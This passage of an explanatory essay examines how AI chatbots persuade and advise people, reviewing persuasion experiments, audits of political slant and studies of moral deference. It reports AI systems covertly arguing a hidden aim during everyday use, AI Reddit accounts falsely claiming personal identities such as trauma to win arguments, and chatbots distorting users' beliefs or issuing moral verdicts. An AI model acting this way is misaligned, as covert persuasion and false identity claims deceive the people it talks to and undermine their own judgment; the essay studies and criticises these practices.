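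People raise some subjects with chatbots much more often than others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8%, while relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9% of messages. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would send about 11 such messages in eight weeks. The number probably varies a lot between users, and some requests for practical guidance may raise moral questions too. Luettgau and colleagues found that about a third of British chatbot users had asked about politics or current affairs in the four weeks around a general election. The share is probably lower in politically quieter months.

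### Campaigns struggle to get a hearing

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a persuasive chatbot by running an advert on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, fewer than 1% had a conversation in which they made at least two statements (73 conversations). In the researchers' survey experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If the conversations from the advert had the same effect, average support among everyone who saw it would rise by about 0.04 points.

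Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. Simon cites this comparison as a sign that persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory, but it assumes that chatbots would keep their full effect in the real world while adverts would keep only 1% of theirs. The 1% was the lowest answer when Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. With the median answer of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

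Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they persuaded people more than campaign adverts did, whereas the earlier experiments had found the two about equal. Greater persuasiveness increases the effect of each conversation but doesn't make people more willing to start one.

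Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why there is so little sign of AI persuasion in the world if AI can out-argue expert humans. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the 2026 American midterm elections, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Covert foreign operations also had little success, with none of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scoring above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

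Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode", because the participants have already agreed to pay attention. Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

The texting figures fit this explanation, because only two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a long exchange. Even a 10-point shift among those voters would move the average across all targeted voters by at most about 0.03 points. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using these texts mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low reply rate doesn't always mean that an attempt at persuasion failed.

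The election results are weaker evidence. Adverts made with AI differ from the conversations used in the experiments that found the largest shifts. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point shift in either direction, so the results would probably look much the same whether AI persuasion had a small effect or none.

The makers of popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns and foreign operations have to win. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that developers could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A chatbot could reach these users without advertising by slipping in arguments whenever they mentioned a policy.

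### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Kalla's field experiment, with 3,160 people in three groups, tested whether covert persuasion shifts views during everyday use. Eight weeks of covert arguments about an economic policy shifted attitudes by only 0.034 SD (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question), compared with 0.36 SD (21 points) for a single open conversation.

A rough calculation shows how small an effect the experiment could detect. Assume three equal groups of 1,053 people, no dropout, and a correlation of .7 between first and final ratings. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the estimate, is then

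√(2 / 1,053) × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.031 SD.

Under these assumptions, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 SD, which is 2.8 times its standard error. The covert chatbot's reported effect, 0.034 SD, is well below that. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 SD, or roughly −2 to 4 percentage points on the yes-or-no question, so the covert arguments may have had no effect or nearly three times the reported one. Dropout would widen this range. But even 0.10 SD is less than a third of the open conversation's effect, so chance can't explain the gap between the two.

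Fading might explain some of the gap between the covert shift and the shift from the open conversation. By the end, some of the covert arguments were up to eight weeks old, while the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and 40% of an effect survives each month, about half of their total effect would have faded. Without fading, the covert shift would have been about 0.07 SD, still only a fifth of the open conversation's. Demand effects may also have inflated the shift from the open conversation.

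Much of the remaining gap probably comes from exposure. A chatbot that hides its aim has to wait for the subject to come up, and it can't argue its case for a quarter of an hour without revealing that aim. How much each of these limits contributes depends on how many people raised the policy. If the covert instructions affected only those people, their average shift would be the overall average of 0.034 SD divided by their share of all participants. If one person in ten raised the policy, that would be 0.34 SD, about as much as after an open conversation. If everyone did, it would be just 0.034 SD, meaning the covert arguments barely worked.

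### How far does the result reach?

Kalla's conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies seems right for a policy that most people rarely mention. But the experiment covered only one policy. Someone might go two months without mentioning any economic policy, then ask about five the night before an election.

People who want moral advice raise the subject themselves. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home has chosen the topic, described her situation and probably intends to read the answer. She pays attention more like a participant in an experiment than like a voter who gets an unwanted text.

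*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) gives some idea of how AI advice affects people who choose their own questions. The researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most asked about their own budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. An adviser can therefore influence what people do without much changing how they see the subject, and a survey of attitudes could miss that influence. Because the researchers arranged the conversations, the experiment doesn't show how often people would seek such advice.

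Kalla's comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, so the 0.034 SD difference leaves out any influence that ordinary chatbots have on political views.

A comparison with people who had given up AI would include that influence. Zhao and colleagues showed that such an experiment is possible, at least for a short time, by randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people less lonely. The same design could measure political or moral views. But participants turned to other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI, so a change in their views might come from hearing more from friends as well as less from a chatbot.

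A very small shift could matter if enough people shared it. If a billion people used a chatbot that changed the answers of 1% of them on a policy, 10 million people would answer differently. The effect on a vote would depend on the direction of those changes. Kalla's covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents toward each other, and total support could have stayed the same. A chatbot that favoured one side with everybody would push them all the same way. An experiment with about a thousand people per group is too small to detect whether an ordinary slant changes as few as 1% of answers.

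Eight weeks may also be too short for changes in values, which Torges expects to come from something more like a long friendship. It matters a lot whether small shifts add up. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers generally accept both that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and that they accumulate over many.

For a chatbot, these two assumptions can lead to very different long-run shifts. If every shift fades completely, with a half-life of 23 days, eight weeks of steady use produces about four-fifths of the shift that many years would. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If that 14% never fades, five years of the same use would produce about ten times the eight-week shift. For the covert chatbot, that would be about 0.35 SD, as much as one open conversation.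 This is probably too high, since people would get used to the chatbot's arguments and hear other arguments, but an eight-week experiment can't rule it out.

### The Reddit experiment and the problem of consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion in public without telling anyone. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that AI models drafted 16 replies to each post, a model acting as judge picked the best, and an account published it after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from the user's earlier posts.

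The AI accounts on Reddit posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. The person who started a discussion awards a delta to a comment that changed their view. One delta for every 13 comments is notable because nobody had paid these people to read the replies and other users could argue too. But people who post there are asking for counterarguments. A delta also doesn't measure how far a view moved, or whether another comment would have moved it anyway.

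Some of the persuasion relied on false claims about who was speaking. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, in 43% of them. So we can't tell from the deltas how well honest arguments would have done.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract by the researchers, had justified studying the subject by citing warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. Those warnings are a good reason to want the measurement, but they don't justify giving the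 forum's users no chance to refuse.

Asking for full consent would change the result. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's persuasive instructions in advance, the shift in their views fell by half. As a compromise, researchers could ask people to use a study chatbot whose exact purpose they will learn later, and let them withdraw their data then. But those who agree may be unusually trusting, and they may not ask a researcher's chatbot the questions they would ask their own. Researchers could also invite people to share their existing chat histories. This would show how often users raise political and moral questions, without deceiving them, but it wouldn't show what their views would have been without the chatbot's answers.

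## What do the adviser's own words reveal about its influence?

Researchers can audit an adviser's answers, which means checking them systematically, without recruiting anyone to read them. Auditors look for framing, which is the choice of words, order and emphasis, and for omission, which means leaving out a consideration included in a stated reference list of relevant ones. They can repeat an audit cheaply whenever a company changes its model. But an audit covers only the text, so it can't show on its own that anyone's views have shifted.

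### How to audit an answer

Suppose auditors want to know whether an AI adviser slants its answers about the congestion charge. They start by listing five points for the charge (less traffic, cleaner air, faster buses, safer streets and money for public transport) and five against it (the cost to poorer drivers, lost trade for shops, extra traffic on nearby streets, the expense of running the cameras and the loss of privacy).

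Next, auditors ask the adviser about the charge many times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. They reword the question and add mirrored pairs, such as "Why is the charge a good idea?" and "Why is the charge a bad idea?" How they write these prompts can change the result a great deal. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares prompts made from fill-in templates with ones written by a language model. The model Grok 4.3 went along with the slant of pro-Russian questions about the war in Ukraine much less when the prompts were templates. On requests for information, its average stance score was 1.22 with templates and 0.12 with AI-written prompts.

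At least two people then code each answer separately. They record which considerations appear, in what order, how many words each one gets and how confident the wording is. They could rate confidence using the scheme from an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). Words like "might" and "possibly" count as low confidence, words like "clearly" and "proven" count as high, and an answer with neither counts as medium.

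Say the typical answer is 300 words long. It mentions four of the points for the charge (all except faster buses) and two of the points against it (the cost to poorer drivers and lost trade). It spends 210 words, or 70%, on the points in favour. The first thing to calculate is

coverage = considerations mentioned / considerations on the list.

This is 6/10, or 60%, overall, but 80% for one side and 40% for the other.

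The words are split 70% to 30%, almost entirely because of the missing objections. With four points on one side and two objections on the other, giving every point the same number of words would already produce a split of 67% to 33%. Order could add to the slant, because if both objections come in the last two sentences, a reader who stops early won't see either.

The auditors can also measure the distance from a reference distribution, which here is half the words for each side. The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

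½ × (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2.

If the adviser's words split 70–30 between two sides and the reference is 50–50, a fifth of the words would have to change sides to match the reference. Another common measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is 0.03 in this example, so a small value can reflect a noticeable imbalance.

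Averaging over many answers can hide a slant completely. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented case with two equally large groups, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose an option. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Similarly, an adviser could give 80% of its words to the charge's benefits when the user supports the charge and 20% when the user opposes it. Its answers would look balanced on average, although every user got a slanted one. Auditors therefore need separate figures for users who have revealed different views.

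### An omission depends on the list

The verdict of 80% against 40% depends on the ten considerations that the auditors chose. Here is the same answer with two other lists.

| Reference list | Points for, mentioned | Points against, mentioned | Share of the list that is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The auditors' ten considerations | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |
| Points that at least a tenth of residents raised in a survey | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 67% |
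| A list from the local shopkeepers' association | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 33% |

Compared with the residents' list, the adviser leaves out nothing, and 70% of its words are for the charge, close to the list's 67%. Compared with the shopkeepers' list, it leaves out eight objections. But the shopkeepers could have lengthened their list just by splitting "lost trade" into fewer customers, more expensive deliveries and staff who can't afford to drive in. Counting considerations also treats them as equally important, and few people would give privacy and air quality the same weight. Auditors should therefore publish their list and say who drew it up. Repeating the calculation with a list from the other side would show whether the result changes.

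Researchers can collect people's opinions instead of writing the list of views themselves. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions and grouped similar opinions into clusters. A model's score is the fraction of clusters that its answer represents. The eight models they tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer left out more than half of the views.

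That shortfall may be partly due to the scoring. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the benchmark often favours an answer with one clear stance over an answer that sets out several. The objection comes from researchers who train models to set out several views, but it is plausible, since people may not feel represented by an answer that gives their opinion one sentence out of ten. Such a scoring preference could also help explain why models with higher coverage scores tend to be less politically neutral, a result cited in *Coordinates of Capability* (2026).

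*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits online discussions into a list of single, non-overlapping claims. Models covered fewer of these claims when the user's belief was revealed, which is a form of sycophancy.

A coverage score doesn't show which points are missing, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for not reporting this. Leaving out the cost to poorer drivers would probably matter more to Ana than leaving out the expense of the cameras. The score also depends on how detailed the auditors' categories are. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which compares AI-written book reviews with human ones, the best set-up covered 98% of the topics human reviewers discussed, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics. Similarly, an adviser can mention shops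 without saying what worries shopkeepers.

### What the large audits have found

Most large audits measure stance or symmetry instead of checking answers against a list. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on requests for writing help. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining every version with every template gives about 2.5 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000. A language model classified each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals.

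When the prompt was neutral, every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses on an issue received the same classification. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 issues, and on 111 of these it was for or against rather than neutral. Nearly everyone would want some of these stances, such as opposition to domestic violence. Others concern issues that divide Americans, such as gender-inclusive language, which the model consistently favoured. But "helping the homeless" was also among the issues it wrote about most positively, and people mainly disagree about how to do that, so the 111 can't be read as a count of partisan slants.

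The researchers compared the models' answers on 20 issues with those of American voters who had answered the same questions on a website. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour), the models differed on average by 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models were at about −0.5. The voters were volunteers and the 20 issues were not a representative selection, but the gap is large. The models' answers date from November 2024 and July 2025, so newer models may differ.

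Röttger and colleagues call the ten models strikingly similar because the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two was below 0.03. This is less similar than it sounds, because a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split had the same divergence in the worked example. The least similar pair of models could therefore differ by about that much on every issue. Models from the same family were closer, with values below 0.01.

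Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported, so three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail.

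| Model | Even-handed pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions and the other two ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the result.

A high score also doesn't rule out a default slant. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini wrote favourably about 167 of the 212 issues in IssueBench and critically about 197. It could argue either side of most issues, yet it took a side on about half of them without being asked to. An adviser that writes equally good essays for and against the congestion charge may give 70% of its words to the benefits when Ana just asks what to think.

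OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions that the company wrote on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias. One of these, asymmetric coverage, is close to omission and includes leaving out legitimate perspectives when the user hasn't asked for one side. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare with neutral questions and moderate with charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a low score above zero isn't necessarily evidence of a slant.

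OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The evaluation also excludes web search, where ChatGPT could also leave things out through its choice of sources.

### Can the graders be trusted?

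Human coders can agree closely when the categories are clear. In IssueBench, two people who classified 500 responses disagreed on only 14. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.97. But they had helped write the guidelines, so other coders might agree less. Anthropic's human graders agreed on only 85% of pairs in a similar evaluation.

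AI graders are faster than human graders and sometimes more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. But two graders that miss the same biases can agree and both be wrong, and the similar slants in IssueBench make that a real possibility. Some of the disagreement among human graders may come from people with different politics noticing different things, which is useful information in an audit of bias.

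Suppose a grader notices 90% of missing points in favour of the charge but only 60% of missing objections. An adviser that leaves out 60 supporting points and 90 objections would look balanced, because the grader would notice 54 of each. Auditors could measure these detection rates by deleting known points from complete answers, equally often on each side, and counting how many deletions the grader catches for each.

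Checking an AI grader against people is better than checking it against another AI model. The grader in IssueBench, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the ten models under test, but Röttger and colleagues checked it against human labels. On two sets of responses it scored 0.77 and 0.78 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories, where the maximum is 1. Most of its errors were between responses that argued only for one side and those that mostly did, and it hardly ever mistook a response in favour for one against. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that their AI judge ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88.

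Graders can also disagree about what a rule means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. This mattered most for Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

Ordinary users with different politics are the obvious judges of perceived slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. People can be wrong about slant, but a shared political bias can't easily explain why members of opposing parties agree.

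### What a log should keep

Auditors need a log of the conversations to know what real users saw. The log needs the full text in its original order, including the user's messages, along with the date and exact model version. It also needs the hidden instructions, any web pages the model retrieved and anything the model had stored about the user. Without the retrieved pages, an auditor couldn't tell whether the adviser left out an objection or never found it.

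The model version belongs in the log because companies replace models quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 took one for 34% of strongly liberal users. Nobody can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available. Information about the user also belongs in the log, because the audit found that Grok's answers about guns varied with the side the user had taken on abortion. It found this in no other system it tested.

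Even a perfect log of the conversation doesn't record how much of an answer the person read, what she thought before reading it, what she heard elsewhere or what she would have thought without the answer. The log also usually ends before she votes or makes up her mind.

### What real conversations show

The largest study of such records concerns risks to the user's judgment more than political slant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. After a first filter, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, that the user might hand over moral judgments to it, and that the user might hand over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values.

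About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) posed a severe risk to the user's picture of reality, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to moral judgment, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" The AI often gave one, for example by calling a partner "toxic", and users rarely pushed back.

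These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

The researchers call these risks "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values, often sending a message that the AI had drafted and that they later regretted. The researchers found no cases in which the AI had distorted someone's moral judgment. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because the researchers could detect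 one only if the user recognized the harm and said so in the same conversation. If Ana went from 60 to 68 without mentioning it, her log would not show the change.

User ratings don't help identify risky conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Users may have liked being told they were right, or the advice may have been good.

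### From slanted text to a shift

Ana might read the answer that gives 70% of its words to the charge's benefits and keep the same view, because she already knew those points or skimmed the text. A balanced answer might shift her view by 10 points if one of the objections was new to her. Even a strong correlation between the text and shifts in view doesn't show that the text caused them. In the *Levers* experiments, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but a talkative, open-minded participant could have drawn out more claims and also been easier to persuade.

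Researchers can solve this by randomizing one feature of the text. To test the effect of order, they could show half the participants the adviser's answer and the other half the same sentences with the objections first, and compare the two groups' ratings. Omission is slightly harder to test, because removing an objection also shortens the answer. Researchers could replace the objection with a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps about when the council first proposed the charge.

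Wu and colleagues randomly varied the detail and confidence of AI-written replies. They had 304 Americans rate 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions, from 0 (certainly false or completely disagree) to 100. Participants could not choose 50, so they had to take a side. They then read an AI-written reply and rated the statement again. A low-detail reply had one source and one fact, while a high-detail reply had at least two of each and some statistics. Either kind could be written with low, medium or high confidence.

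The researchers measured changes of side and changes of strength separately. A "belief switch" means crossing 50. A "belief shift" is the number of points a person moves toward the AI's side:

movement = a × (second rating − first rating),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. If the AI supports the charge, Ana's change from 60 to 68 counts as 8 points of movement and no switch. Someone who goes from 48 to 52 moves only 4 points but switches sides. This is a raw change, since the study had no group without a reply, but comparisons between the kinds of reply are still sound.

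| AI's confidence | Average movement toward its side | Odds of switching sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10.6 points | Baseline |
| Medium | 15.6 points | About twice as high |
| High | 13.2 points | No significant difference |

More detail also more than doubled the odds of a switch, and in the researchers' model, its effect on movement was 3.7 points. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, which must be a mistake. The other averages imply about 13.1 points overall, so if 11.6 is right for low detail, the high-detail average should be about 14.7.

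A study that counted only whether people switched sides would have found no effect from a highly confident tone. Wu and colleagues suggest that this tone strengthens or weakens beliefs but discourages people from reversing them. They may be right, but they compared high and medium confidence only with low confidence, not with each other.

Participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from the AI's actual side in 19.3% of trials, but away from the side they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. So even if a coder labels a text's stance correctly, an audit based on that label can mispredict which way some people will move.

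The experiment by Wu and colleagues has other limits. Participants couldn't ask the AI anything, the researchers didn't follow them up, and the replies to factual claims were always correct. Still, tone alone produced differences of several points, which suggests that audits should code confidence as well as coverage. An adviser could mention all ten considerations at equal length but state the benefits of the charge plainly and put "might" in front of every objection. Coverage and word counts would show no slant. The experiment doesn't show whether such an answer would move people toward the charge, because each reply took only one side. Researchers could test this by giving people two-sided answers that differ only in which side is hedged.

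## Were people persuaded by reasons, or did they defer to the adviser?

Ana asks an AI whether the congestion charge is fair. It says yes, because most poorer residents of her city already travel by bus, and her rating rises from 60 to 68. She may have found the argument convincing. Or she may have deferred to the AI, meaning that she adopted its view because she assumed it knew better, not because its reasons convinced her. Her ratings would be 60 and 68 in either case. A control group can show that the AI caused the 8-point rise, but not how.

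She could also have done some of each. She might have taken the claim about bus passengers on trust, since she couldn't easily check it, and then decided for herself what it meant for fairness.

### The dispute about moral deference

Few people object to deferring to others about physics. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter. We believe the physicist without checking. It seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

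The philosopher Alison Hills objects that people who defer in this way don't gain moral understanding. If Ana accepts only on the AI's word that the charge is fair, she may not notice that the argument for it fails in a city with no buses. Robert Howell objects that deference holds back a person's moral growth and is not how a virtuous person comes to a view.

Other philosophers, including Eric Dietrich, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, put more weight on getting the answer right. If an adviser judges better than Ana does, following it would lead her to treat other people better, which would benefit them whether or not she understands why. This argument is strongest when her mistakes would harm others. But it depends on her knowing that the adviser is more reliable. Experiments can test a physicist's predictions, but Ana can check a moral adviser's record only against her own or other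 people's moral judgments. She might still learn to trust it, as people learn to trust a wise friend whose advice keeps seeming right after they have thought it over.

### Four ways to tell them apart

Researchers can change one thing about the advice, or ask for something more than a rating.

| What researchers do | Expected if people defer | Expected if reasons convince them | Why the result may mislead |
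| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the advice, change the named source | Bigger shift with the more trusted source | Same shift | People may trust both sources equally |
| Keep the source, remove or spoil the reasons | Same shift without reasons | Smaller shift | People may already know the reasons |
| Give the adviser a good or bad record | Smaller shift after a bad record | Same shift | People may judge each answer separately |
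| Ask for an explanation or a judgment of a new case | Poor explanation, no carry-over | Good explanation, sensible carry-over | People can make up reasons afterwards |

Landes and colleagues tried the first three in experiments with people in the UK. In the first experiment, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice and marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "Frederick Shields", who held a PhD in philosophy.

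Under one label, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and under the other label the gap was about 15 points. The 2-point difference between labels was not significant, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −9 to 13, so the experiment doesn't rule out a label effect almost as large as the effect of the advice.

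The second experiment varied the adviser's track record. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma and then tried out "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. For some of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it told them to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. On a quality scale from −50 to 50, people rated this version at −33 and the useful version at 38. AdviceAI then gave everyone a sensible-sounding answer to the original dilemma, and they judged the dilemma again.

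| Final advice | Shift after a good record | Shift after a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 17.6 points toward selfish | 17.6 points toward selfish |
| Altruistic | 6.2 points toward altruistic | 11.5 points toward altruistic |

These shifts are calculated from the coefficients in the paper. The bad record did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence. Adding the two shifts in each column gives a gap between selfish and altruistic advice of 24 points after a good record and 29 after a bad one. Given the margin of error, a good record could widen that gap by at most about 5 points. People also revised their opinion of the useless version after its one sensible answer, to a rating of about 0.

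### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

In the third experiment, all 663 participants used the useful AdviceAI and then got one of three versions of selfish advice. The first gave good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. The second recommended the selfish option without giving reasons and retold the dilemma neutrally to keep the length similar. The third gave the absurd reasons that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels had predicted the sale would go well.

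| Reasons in the advice | Shift |
| --- | --- |
| Good | About 10 points toward selfish |
| None | 7 points toward selfish |
| Absurd | 7 points toward altruistic |

Landes and colleagues conclude that advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none. On their account, people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it unless something is obviously wrong. That would explain why a ridiculous argument mattered when a ridiculous record had not. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, and they advise caution about that result.

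"No more" is too strong. The 3-point advantage of good reasons has a 95% interval from about −1 to 7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The paper doesn't give the 10-point figure separately, but that figure and a margin of error can be calculated from the averages it reports.

### Did people supply the reasons themselves?

A bigger problem with concluding that people deferred is that the dilemma already contains the best reason for selling the laptop online, which is the extra $100. The version without reasons even repeats both prices. Someone who reads "I recommend that you sell it for more money" might think about the $100 again, decide that it matters more than she had thought, and change her answer for that reason, without deferring to the adviser.

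A second look at the dilemma can't explain all of the change, because people in the second experiment moved in both directions, depending on the advice. But a recommendation may work by directing attention to one side's reasons. To separate these effects, researchers would need another group that reads the retold dilemma without a recommendation.

Participants' own reports don't show whether they were persuaded by reasons or deferred to the adviser. People who got good reasons considered the advice better justified than people who got none did, and said it had made them rethink more, but their answers did not move significantly further. Most participants denied that the AI had affected their answer, and they did not accept that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. Either they deferred without realizing it, or some of them were right to say they had not deferred.

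Landes and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in which ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma was as persuasive with a short justification as without one. The same objection applies, because everybody who reads about sacrificing one person to save five can see the main argument on each side.

Reasons that people couldn't think of on their own would make a better test. For instance, AdviceAI might point out that the uncle plans to resell the laptop online. When advisers supply new information, it seems to matter a lot. In the election experiments, telling the AIs to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap between the two sides by more than half. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversations about conspiracy theories on 1,297 people to find out why they worked. The ADL, an American organisation that fights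 antisemitism, cites that research as showing that the effect comes mainly from the facts in the AI's replies.

Even so, a person who changes her mind because of new facts usually has to take the AI's word for them. A long list of figures can also impress someone who doesn't follow the argument. So these results show that content matters, but they don't show that people assessed it well.

The laptop experiments therefore show only that spelling out fairly obvious reasons adds little. They don't establish that people defer to the adviser. The result of the second experiment is also hard to explain as ordinary deference. People defer to a doctor because they think she is good, and they stop if she starts prescribing treatments that make no sense.

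### Does it matter who people think is talking?

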